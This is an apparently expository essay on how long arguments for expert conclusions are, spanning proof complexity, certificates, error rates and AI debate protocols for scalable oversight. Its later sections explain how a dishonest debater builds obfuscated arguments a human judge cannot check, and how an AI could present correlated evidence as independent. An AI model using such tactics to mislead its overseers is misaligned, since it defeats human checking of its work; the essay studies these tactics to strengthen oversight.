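# How long are the arguments people need to check expert conclusions?

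## What a human-checkable justification is and how its length is measured

People have to decide whether to accept expert conclusions they could not have reached themselves, such as a court's decision, a radiologist's reading of a scan, or an engineer's judgment that a reactor is safe. They can check the expert's reasons or trust the source. Most people trust the source nearly all the time, and they could hardly do otherwise. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, calculated that reading one brief, nontechnical summary of human knowledge in a single language would take almost 33 years without sleep, or 143 years at 40 hours a week. For the conclusions that matter most, though, people can sometimes check the reasons, depending a good deal on how long those reasons are. This is more pressing now that AI systems produce answers that no human expert reached first.

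### Measuring length

A *justification* is a set of reasons for a conclusion, in a form another person could examine. The *checker* is the person or program that examines it and accepts or rejects it. The justification's *written length* is the size of the document as it stands, in words, pages or lines of code, and is the easiest to measure. Its *expanded length* is the size it would have if someone wrote out every cited result and skipped step that the checker does not already know. *Checking time* is the hours of qualified attention a checker needs to accept or reject the justification with a stated reliability. The definition includes reliability because a checker could otherwise guess and need almost no time.

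Take a legal opinion of 5,000 words. At 240 words a minute, a person reads it in about 21 minutes. Suppose it cites 40 documents of the same length, none of which the reader knows. The whole is now 205,000 words, or about 14 hours. (The reading speed is an assumption, a round figure for an adult reading ordinary prose. At 180 words a minute the total is 19 hours, and at 300 it is a little over 11.)

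A lawyer who already knows 30 of the 40 documents has only 55,000 words to read, which takes under four hours. So an opinion's expanded length depends on what the reader already knows. It also depends on where the expansion stops. If each of the 40 documents cited 40 more, with no overlap, the total would be about 8.2 million words, or 570 hours of reading. Real citations overlap heavily, so that figure only illustrates how fast the length can grow.

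Checking a text takes at least as long as reading it. A checker also has to compare each claim with the passage cited for it, reread the hard parts and think about what the author left out. Someone who reads only the cited page of each document will finish sooner, but has to trust that the other pages do not undercut it.

Some of what supports a justification is not text. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes a particle physics article of three and a half pages with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig that the team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and improvements to the accelerator, then perhaps another 50 collecting data. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 more analysing roughly a third of that data. The team isolated the 47 events it was looking for from 300,000 measured events. Hardwig noted that many of the authors would not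 know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article.

These figures show what it took to do the work. Checking it would take less, since a checker need not rebuild the accelerator, but would require the photographs and the measurements, and the three and a half pages contain neither. For an empirical claim, expanding the argument eventually leads to data instead of more reasoning, and the checker must then either repeat the measurements or trust whoever made them.

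### Persuasion, verification and understanding

A reader is persuaded by a justification if she comes to believe its conclusion. She has verified it if she went through the steps in a way that would probably have exposed a mistake. She understands why the conclusion is true if she can explain it and use the idea elsewhere. Any of these can happen without the others, though people often talk as if they were the same.

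Mathematics has the clearest examples. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can share and build on. They cite a well-known complaint that William Thurston's work on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces was a major insight, but that its proofs were too incomplete for others to rely on. The reverse happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. De Toffoli and Duede call it an answer but not yet a solution, because although a program had certified the proof, it was still unclear how much human mathematicians would learn from it.

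De Toffoli and Duede have a point about what mathematics is for, but someone who only has to decide whether to accept a conclusion needs verification, and they agree that the formal proof secures certainty. Checking effort therefore measures how much work verification takes. Understanding often reduces that work, because a reader who sees why a claim should hold will notice sooner when a step goes wrong.

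### Must a person be able to follow the argument?

Philosophers took up this question after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof split the problem into more than a thousand cases, far too many to work through without a computer. Appel recalled that people over 40 in an early audience could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 could not believe it of a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation.

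Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 argument about the four-colour proof is still the standard starting point, and *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs it step by step. On the traditional view, proofs are convincing, surveyable (a person can go through them) and formalizable (someone could rewrite them in a formal logical language). The four-colour proof convinces mathematicians and they could formalize it, but nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Confidence in the result therefore rests partly on how computers behave, as confidence in an experiment rests on the instruments. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first mathematical theorem people knew from experience, and that the concept of proof had to change.

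Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. In Teller's view, an argument too complicated for one mathematician to follow is still the same kind of thing, but there is more reason to worry that it contains a mistake. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker made a different objection, that calculation by hand also has an empirical element. Teller's reply seems right, and it suggests that a long argument is harder to check but no less an argument.

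Part of the trouble was that Tymoczko, as Secco and Pereira point out, used "survey" sometimes to mean taking in a whole proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it line by line. An argument that nobody can take in at a glance can still be a *human-judgeable argument*, meaning that a person can assess each of its steps, however many there are.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, asked what mathematicians demand of a proof, given that they accept some very long ones with steps missing, and proposed transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert who considers its steps will come to believe the conclusion, without needing to know how the author produced them.

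By contrast, a fast test for whether a large number is prime can give strong evidence without giving the reader a proof. The test picks smaller numbers at random and runs a quick calculation on each. If the large number is not prime, the calculation will show this for at least three quarters of the smaller numbers, so the chance that *k* random picks all miss it is at most 1 in 4 to the power *k*. Fifteen picks bring that chance below one in a billion, which is probably safer than many published proofs. But a reader who sees only the fifteen numbers and the calculations has to trust that the picks were random, because the author could have chosen ones that were bound to miss. If a pick does show that the number is not prime, anyone can repeat that calculation and be sure.

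So a justification can be very short and still impossible to check from the page. By Easwaran's standard the physics article fails too, and so does a doctor's note that records what the doctor felt when pressing a patient's abdomen. Easwaran allows an author to skip whatever the relevant experts can fill in or see past, which varies with the audience. A set theorist may be content with a one-line appeal to a standard axiom where a mathematician from another field would want more. Expanded length therefore has to be measured relative to what the checker already knows. Easwaran grants that every mathematician may have to rely on someone else's word for some part of an exceptionally long proof, but there is no single step that all of them must take on trust.

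### Judging the source instead

A layperson who can't check a claim can still have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig thought this could make the layperson's belief rational even if they couldn't understand the expert's evidence, and that a layperson who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with worse beliefs. He added that a chain of such appeals justifies belief only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

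Deferring to experts doesn't tell a novice what to believe when the experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five things a novice could use to choose between two of them: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and other assessments of their competence, signs of bias, and *track records*, meaning how accurate each has been in the past. The arguments are of limited help because only a specialist can assess many of their premises. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman called this indirect justification and warned that a polished debater can fake such a performance.

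Counting how many experts agree can mislead. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Disciples who repeat whatever their teacher believes add no evidence, however many there are.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best resource. People without training can't tell today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right gives them reason to trust the next one without following the calculation. This only works when outsiders can eventually see the answer for themselves, and for many legal, medical and policy questions they never can.

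Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use such criteria to settle a real dispute. Well-prepared advocates will outshine genuine experts who lack debating skill. Judging whether a consensus is properly independent also takes expertise, because one has to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other. Levy thinks the criteria let people extend trust they already have to new sources, so the criteria work for those who trusted the right people to begin with. If Levy is right, trusting the source is a weaker substitute for checking than Goldman hoped, which is a reason to find out how far checking can go.

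### Proof assistants and the oversight of AI

Software can do some of the checking. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks proofs written in an exact formal language. The author states the theorem and gives the steps. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms and results it has already checked.

To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, the author first defines an even number as twice some whole number. The two given numbers are then twice *a* and twice *b*. The author has to supply *a* + *b* as the whole number whose double is their sum, and Lean confirms the arithmetic. A textbook would probably replace these steps with the word "clearly". A proof that spells them out for Lean to check is a *formal proof*, and it is usually longer than the version a mathematician would publish.

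A person relying on a Lean proof may not have to read it. She does have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. She also has to trust the software. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, considers this a modest request, since doing mathematics already means "trusting tens of thousands of pages of other people's work". The larger restriction is that someone must be able to state the conclusion formally. Lean could check whether a drug's safety follows from premises about patients and doses, but not whether those premises are true.

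For everything else the checker is still a person, which makes the length of arguments a problem for AI safety. Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their outputs, making the models more likely to produce what the raters preferred. This works badly once the outputs depend on knowledge the raters lack. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, usually by reducing a hard question to easier ones that a person can answer reliably.

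Such a reduction needs an argument that people can get through. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from about 2023 on work at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, describes a method meant to leave a human judge fully satisfied that an answer is correct. The speaker said that if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, "we're stuck", and gave the example of a question that a person could settle only by going through an exponential number of cases. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, was originally proposed partly to get around this limit. How often the limit would matter depends on how long the arguments are for the questions people want answered.

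Theorems in logic and complexity theory can show that some true statements have no short proof, or that a checker needs to read very little, but they mostly concern worst cases, and ordinary questions may be much easier. Counts of pages and words give the exact written length of real documents, and the documents' citations give some idea of the expanded length, but counts don't measure the quality of the reasoning. Case reports, such as the history of how referees dealt with one enormous proof, come closest to recording how much work checking took, though people tend to write up the unusual cases. Measuring how often checkers accept something false requires controlled experiments with planted errors or known answers, and these typically last hours, while serious checking can take months. For arguments that nobody has produced yet, including most of what people hope to get from advanced AI,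 we have only expert judgement about how long they would be.

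## What logic and complexity theory prove about the length of proofs

Some answers that take years to find can be checked in minutes. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole convinced an audience that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by silently writing out the multiplication 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", according to *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (Pratt, 1975). The two factors are a *certificate*, which is data that lets a checker confirm an answer much faster than she could have found it.

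### Certificates

It is less obvious how to certify that a number *is* prime, since the claim is that no factors exist. Pratt's certificate for a prime *p* starts with a number *x*. Dividing *x*^(*p*−1) by *p* must leave a remainder of 1. For every prime *q* that divides *p* − 1, dividing *x*^((*p*−1)/*q*) by *p* must leave a remainder other than 1. Such an *x* exists only if *p* is prime. The checker also has to know that each *q* is prime, so each *q* needs its own certificate, and so on down to 2.

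For 47, *x* = 5 works. The primes that divide 46 are 2 and 23. Dividing 5^46 by 47 leaves a remainder of 1, while 5^23 leaves 46 and 5^2 leaves 25, so 47 is prime if 23 is. The certificate for 23 depends on 11 in the same way, 11 depends on 5, and 5 depends on 2.

Pratt proved that the whole certificate fits in at most 4 log₂ *p* lines. For a prime of 300 digits, that is just under 4,000 lines, whereas trying every possible divisor could take around 10^150 divisions. Whoever writes the certificate still has to factor *p* − 1, which may take a lot of work. *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (Wimmer and Noschinski, 2013) verified the method in a proof assistant, and a 2024 update used it to check primes from published cryptographic standards.

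Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a certificate that a fast program can check. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but anyone given a list of 300 such users can confirm that they are all friends by looking up 44,850 pairs.

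If no such group exists, it is hard to see what anyone could show a checker other than the whole search. *Co-NP* is the class of questions for which every *no* answer has a certificate that a fast program can check. Complexity theorists conjecture that NP and co-NP differ. If they do, some true statements of the form "no solution exists" have no short certificate. A proof that NP and co-NP differ would also show that P, the class of questions a fast program can answer unaided, differs from NP. If P and NP were the same, a fast program could answer the Facebook question, whether the answer is yes or no, and a checker could rerun the program to confirm it.

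P versus NP is still open. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026) put his own confidence at 96 per cent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Many questions people ask experts have this negative form, such as whether a program is free of exploitable bugs or whether no cheaper design would work. Some negative claims still have short proofs. Calling a number prime means it has no factors other than 1 and itself, and Pratt found a short certificate for this by using the structure of primes.

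### The same theorem in different systems

Buss's *Propositional Proof Complexity* gives a theorem that connects certificates to proofs: NP equals co-NP if and only if some proof system has a polynomial-length proof of every tautology. A tautology is a formula that is true whatever values its true-or-false variables take. Logicians have therefore taken proof systems one at a time and looked for tautologies that need long proofs in each.

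Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, studied the pigeonhole principle: if *n* + 1 pigeons go into *n* holes, at least two share a hole. *Resolution*, a method that many automatic reasoning programs use, has a single rule. From "A or *x*" and "B or not *x*" it derives "A or B". To prove the pigeonhole principle this way, one assumes that every pigeon has a hole and no two share, then applies the rule until a contradiction appears. Haken proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest such proof, and in fact it grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. (Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, credit Haken only with a "superpolynomial" bound and later authors with exponential ones. The difference is probably in the yardstick, because the formula itself grows with the cube of the number of pigeons.)

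Richer systems have short proofs of the same principle. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow found one that repeatedly shrinks the problem. Suppose *n* + 1 pigeons are in *n* holes and no two share. Each round removes the last pigeon and closes the last hole. If another pigeon was in the closed hole, it moves to the hole the removed pigeon left, so still no two pigeons share. After *n* − 1 rounds, two pigeons and one hole remain, so the pigeons must share, which is a contradiction.

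In their system, a new variable can abbreviate a longer formula, which keeps the proof to polynomial length. Buss notes that without the abbreviations the formulas roughly triple in length every round, so 20 rounds would make them about 3.5 billion times longer. Written length and expanded length can differ this much even in a proof with one simple idea. Buss later found a polynomial-length proof without abbreviations that counts the pigeons, but it has to build binary addition out of logical formulas, while a person who can already count needs only a sentence.

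Making resolution slightly stronger doesn't always make proofs short. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, studied a version of resolution that can also reason about whether a sum of bits is odd or even. For *n* = 2^*ℓ* holes, with *ℓ* at least 32, Braun showed that any proof of a version of the pigeonhole principle in this system needs more than exp(*n*/(32768*ℓ*²)) lines. The smallest case the theorem covers has about 4.3 billion holes, and its proof needs at least roughly 4 × 10^55 lines. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for ordinary textbook propositional logic, and according to Braun the problem is open even for a restricted form of it.

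Kurt Gödel had announced a much larger gap in 1936. First-order arithmetic deals with whole numbers, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel's theorem is that for any function *f* a computer could calculate, however fast it grows, some theorem of each system has a proof of *k* steps in the next system up, while its shortest proof in the lower system takes more than *f*(*k*) steps.

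*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) recounts that Gödel never gave a proof of his claim. Others proved versions that counted symbols instead of steps, or that restricted the language. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first known proof of the original claim.

When length is measured in symbols, a stronger theory can have much shorter proofs of some sentences. One example is "theory T has no proof of a contradiction with *n* symbols or fewer". If T is one of the usual theories of arithmetic, it can prove this sentence for each particular *n*, but the proof needs at least *n*^*ε* symbols, for some fixed *ε* above zero. The sentence itself can be very short, because a few symbols are enough to name an enormous *n*. A stronger theory that proves T is consistent can then prove the sentence for each *n* in a few lines.

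The checker pays for the shorter proof with an extra assumption. Someone who doubts the stronger axioms gains nothing from it.

### Finding a proof of bounded length

A short proof can still be hard to find. In a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel (1956) asked how many steps the best possible machine would need, in the worst case, to decide whether a formula has a proof of *n* symbols. If that number grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², Gödel wrote, a machine could replace all of mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions except the choice of axioms. They could pick an *n* so large that, if the machine found no proof, it would make no sense to think about the problem further.

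Gödel thought such a machine was quite possible. The letter came to light around 1989, and *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* (Urquhart, 2014) regards its question as arguably the first statement of P versus NP. Gödel also asserted, without proof, that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to *n*, and *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) confirmed this. That bound is far too weak to rule the machine out. Buss also argues less formally against the machine, on the grounds that mathematics is hard for people and machines even when they work together, and that some of the hard questions concern proofs of moderate length.

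If such a machine found a proof, a person could check it. But if it answered that there is no proof of up to *n* symbols, which is another claim that no solution exists, the person might have to take that answer on trust.

### How errors add up

So far the checker has been a program that makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that a person checks a proof of 1,000 steps and judges each one correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that she judges all of them correctly is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, she could misjudge only about 1 step in 20,000 on average.

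A lapse in checking matters only where a step is wrong, so 37 per cent isn't the chance that the proof is right. If the author gets 1 step in 100 wrong and the checker misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors, the chance that the checker catches every error is about 99 per cent.

The calculation also depends heavily on whether errors at different steps are independent. If nine checkers in ten make no mistakes, while the tenth has misunderstood a definition and misjudges 1 step in 100, the average failure rate is still 1 in 1,000 per step, but a randomly chosen checker now has about a 90 per cent chance of judging the whole proof correctly. Without assuming independence, the chance at that average rate could be anything from zero to 99.9 per cent.

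David Hume made a similar argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He held that the rules of arithmetic are certain but people make mistakes when applying them, so in practice a demonstration gives only probability. He then argued that our estimate of our own reliability is also fallible, as is any correction to that estimate, and that these repeated doubts eventually leave no confidence at all. This last conclusion doesn't follow, because someone unsure whether she misjudges 1 step in 500 or 1 in 2,000 may have to revise her confidence up as easily as down.

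Hume also saw the main reply, that a mathematician grows more confident each time she goes over a proof, and more still when her colleagues approve it. If a second checker fails independently at the same rate, the chance that both misjudge a given step falls to one in a million, and the chance that they never both misjudge the same step rises to 99.9 per cent. Separate arguments for the same conclusion also help. If three independent arguments each have a 37 per cent chance of being flawless, the chance that at least one is flawless is about 75 per cent.

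But people who check the same argument tend to make mistakes at the same steps. If the second checker also fails on a tenth of the steps that the first one gets wrong, the 99.9 per cent falls to about 90. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda, warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. It adds that an AI system could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. So correlated lapses between checkers remove much of the benefit of having several, even though correlated lapses across the steps of a proof can be fairly harmless.

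### Proofs a reader can spot-check

Reading a few random lines of an ordinary proof is a poor way to check it, because the reader will usually miss a single bad step among 1,000. A *probabilistically checkable proof* is a proof rewritten so that any error affects a large part of the text.

A simple version uses a table of sums. Suppose the original proof consists of three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. The author writes down the sum of every possible selection of them, counting 1 + 1 as 0, which makes eight entries. Changing *a* alone changes four of them. To test whether the entries really are such sums, the reader picks two selections at random, adds their entries, and compares the result with the entry for the bits that are in exactly one of the two selections. She reads only three bits, and a table that is far from a correct table of sums will often fail the test.

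She also has to test the steps of the proof, which the author has turned into equations between bits. She adds together a random selection of the equations. If even one equation is false, the combined equation is false with probability one half. She tests the combined equation by looking up what she needs in a second table, for products of bits. If each round catches a bad proof half the time, 20 rounds will let it through about once in a million.

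The table of sums doubles in size with each extra bit, and the table of products grows much faster, so nobody could use them for a long proof. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, achieves the same effect with rewritten proofs of polynomial length. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the encoding allows a non-trivial check of a solution from only three randomly chosen bits. A reader who checks a proof this way verifies the result but learns nothing about why it is true.

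None of this works for an argument in ordinary English, because turning "this step is correct" into equations requires an exact rule for correctness. When the rule is "a sensible person would accept this inference", the only way to apply it is to ask a person. An error in one inference then stays confined to that inference, because no equation connects the person's answer about it to their answers about the others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box, which is how they model human judgement. Their method instead has two AI systems compete, and it builds on debate, whose original form could in theory handle PSPACE, a very large class of problems.

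### Worst cases and ordinary questions

Lower bounds such as Haken's concern the hardest cases and describe how proof length grows as problems get larger without limit. The questions people bring to experts may be nothing like those problems. *Computational Complexity* makes this point about P and NP. The two could be equal but the algorithm too slow ever to use, or they could differ while existing programs do well on the problems people care about.

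A recent result shows how far such theorems can be from practice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about true-or-false variables, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

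We can also expect many expert conclusions to have arguments of manageable length, because a person who reaches a conclusion by reasoning does so within a working life, and a checker can skip the dead ends. The reasoning may still rest on data or on trained perception that the expert can't write down. This limit on length doesn't apply to conclusions that a machine reaches first, since a program can work through more cases than anyone could read, as some computer-generated proofs already do.

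## Protocols in which a person reads only part of a long argument

A person can sometimes check an argument that is too long to read if someone with an interest in refuting it has read it and will say where to look. For example, a client who can't get through a 900-page contract might ask a lawyer who opposes it to find the worst clause. If that clause is acceptable, the client has some reason to trust the rest, though how much depends on how well the lawyer searches.

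### The debate procedure

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied this idea in 2018 when they proposed debate between two AI systems. The systems take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other one. A human judge then picks the winner, whose reward equals the loser's penalty. Training repeats this over many questions, in the hope that honesty becomes the winning strategy because the opponent can expose a lie.

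The judge only needs to be able to settle the last point in dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge settles this by looking up the version number.

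The mathematical form of the procedure is more rigid. Suppose Alice claims that a computation of 1,048,576 steps ends in "yes", and Bob denies it. Alice writes down what the computer's memory contained halfway through. Bob says which half he disputes, Alice writes down the memory at the midpoint of that half, and so on. Since 1,048,576 is 2^20, a single step is left after 20 halvings. The judge looks at the memory before and after that step and checks whether the step follows the computer's rules. Checking all the steps at a minute each would take nearly nine working years.

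If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake whatever midpoint she gives, because two correct halves would lead to the correct answer. So Bob always has a false claim to pursue. If Alice is honest, both halves are correct every time, and Bob ends up disputing a correct step.

Doubling the length of the chain adds only one round. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible states, so a program that fits in that memory and eventually stops takes fewer than 2^1000 steps. 1,000 halvings are therefore enough to reduce the chain to a single step. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer with an amount of memory polynomial in the input's length, however long it runs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debates of polynomial length, before a judge limited to polynomial time, can settle exactly these questions. PSPACE contains NP,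 where a certificate works like a debate in which one side speaks once and the other doesn't speak.

The judge may have to read even less than this. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that the judge has to look at. Suppose the computation has about a million simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every one, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that operation and three more for its two inputs and Alice's result.

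In a longer debate, the debaters can apply the same trick to the judge's own work. The judge then has to read only on the order of log *n* bits for any question in PSPACE with an input of *n* bits, and no method can use fewer than log *n* if the answer depends on every bit of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number at around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. This is a little optimistic, because their bound depends on how much computing the judge would otherwise do. If the judge would otherwise do *n*³ operations, the bound is still only about 63 bits.

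Both theorems give the debaters unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob always knows which half contains the mistake because he has unlimited computing power, but real debaters often won't know. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments at OpenAI in 2020 in which people debated physics problems in front of a human judge. The judges had to pass a short test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves.

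The researchers changed the rules whenever the dishonest side found a trick. Dishonest debaters were evasive, so the researchers required both sides to state precise claims and carried one disputed claim into the next round. Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers let the opponent question one of the speaker's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

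One tactic still worked after all the changes. The dishonest debater gave a long argument containing a fatal mistake that neither side could find. This is called an *obfuscated argument*, and Barnes and Christiano show how to construct one in formal logic.

To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "if A then F". In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A then F" is false when A is true and true when A is false, so exactly one of Alice's two claims is false. Bob knows that F is false but knows nothing about A, so he can't tell which claim to attack.

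Alice then splits each of these claims in two. To defend "A", she picks a new statement B, again equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "if B then A" and "if (if B then A), then A". Both are true if A is true, but exactly one is false if A is false. Which one is false depends on B, and Bob knows nothing about B. Alice defends "if A then F" in the same way, with another new statement. Splitting therefore never changes the number of false claims. After 20 levels she has 1,048,576 claims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob has about a one in a million chance of finding it by guessing.

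Bob can be sure that an argument contains a mistake and still be unable to find it. In a standard example, Alice claims that a number of several hundred digits is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob runs a fast primality test, which shows that the number has a factor but not where it is, so he knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range until only a factor was left. But factoring such numbers is so hard that a widely used form of encryption depends on that difficulty.

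Experts are often in Bob's position. A physicist may know the answer to a problem from a neat method, or from having solved many like it, but that may not help her find the mistake in someone else's roundabout derivation. She could tell the judge that the derivation looks suspicious, but if her reason is years of practice, the judge can't check that either. Barnes and Christiano think there are far more cases in which experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident than cases in which they could write out, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson can verify step by step.

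The judge sees almost the same thing whether Alice is honest or not. Alice says a complicated argument is sound, and Bob says it contains a mistake that he can't locate. The steps the judge checks are all correct in an honest argument and almost all correct in an obfuscated one. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and easy to break. Two examples had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

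Barnes and Christiano doubted that the prime-number trick would fool anyone in practice, because Bob could explain that testing for primes is easy but finding factors is hard. But as far as they could tell, they could construct convincing obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They gave examples but did not report how often judges fell for them, so the experiments show that the tactic exists but not how often it would succeed.

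Researchers had hoped that debate could verify even exponentially long arguments, but they concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for the debaters to search completely, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not overturn it. Later work has developed both options.

### Writing the whole argument out

In doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023), Alice has to write out every step of her argument. Bob reads them all and names one, and the judge checks only that one. Obfuscation fails because Bob can go through the steps in order and predict what a person would say about each. Brown-Cohen et al. proved that for an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps of computation and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*.

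A version of the theorem covers steps on which people may disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she considers it clearly flawed. She has to state what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters vote on whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who say it is flawed is close enough to the share she stated.

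The number of votes depends on how much the final answer can shift when the judgements shift slightly. Even if the answer shifts no more than the judgements do, the constants in the published procedure imply about 20 million votes on the disputed step. Those constants are probably far from the best possible, but a "constant" amount of human judgement can still be large.

The bigger restriction is that there must be an argument of polynomial length that a person can judge, and Alice must be able to write it. An AI system may reach its answer in far fewer steps than any argument a person could judge would take, for instance by using patterns it learned from an enormous body of text. Laying out the support for one such pattern could require going back through much of that text.

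The human-judgeable version of an AI system's computation could be too long for any debater to write down, even if it is only polynomially longer than the computation itself. A widely held view in computer science is that any physical computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, and human judgement is presumably a computation too, so the increase in length should be polynomial. But *n*^100 is a polynomial, and at that rate ten steps of the system's reasoning could become 10^100 steps for a person.

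### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, again splits claims into smaller ones, but Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and repeats this process with that subclaim. Finally, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains if Bob's probability was off in the direction she said. Along the way, she also gains if she correctly predicts how his probabilities for the subclaims will be inconsistent with the one he gave for the claim they came from.

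Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says each is 90 per cent likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so an obfuscated argument earns her nothing on average.

Some honest arguments now also fail. If Alice's conclusion needs all ten subclaims and all ten are true, a dishonest Bob can say that each is 90 per cent likely and that exactly one is false. Each of his numbers is off by only 0.1, so Alice wins little by exposing them. The guarantee for true claims therefore requires *stability*. A step is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε* whenever each subclaim has probability at most *ε* of being wrong.

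A majority vote can be quite stable. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. To overturn it, a critic would have to discredit 17 of the 66, about a quarter, so *ρ* is about 4. If the claim needed all 99 studies to be right, *ρ* would be 99.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win if she has a stable way of splitting the question and can answer every subclaim. A dishonest Alice gains almost nothing on average, even if her argument is unstable. So when an honest Alice can't meet these conditions, the procedure rejects some true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones. The bound on Bob's computing grows eightfold with each added subclaim, a factor of about a billion for ten of them, so Alice can't split a claim very finely. The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

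*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round, with odds he calculates from the structure of the argument. He doesn't need any idea which subclaims are false. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support her but most don't, she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and a random pick from the 66 will be one of those about a quarter of the time.

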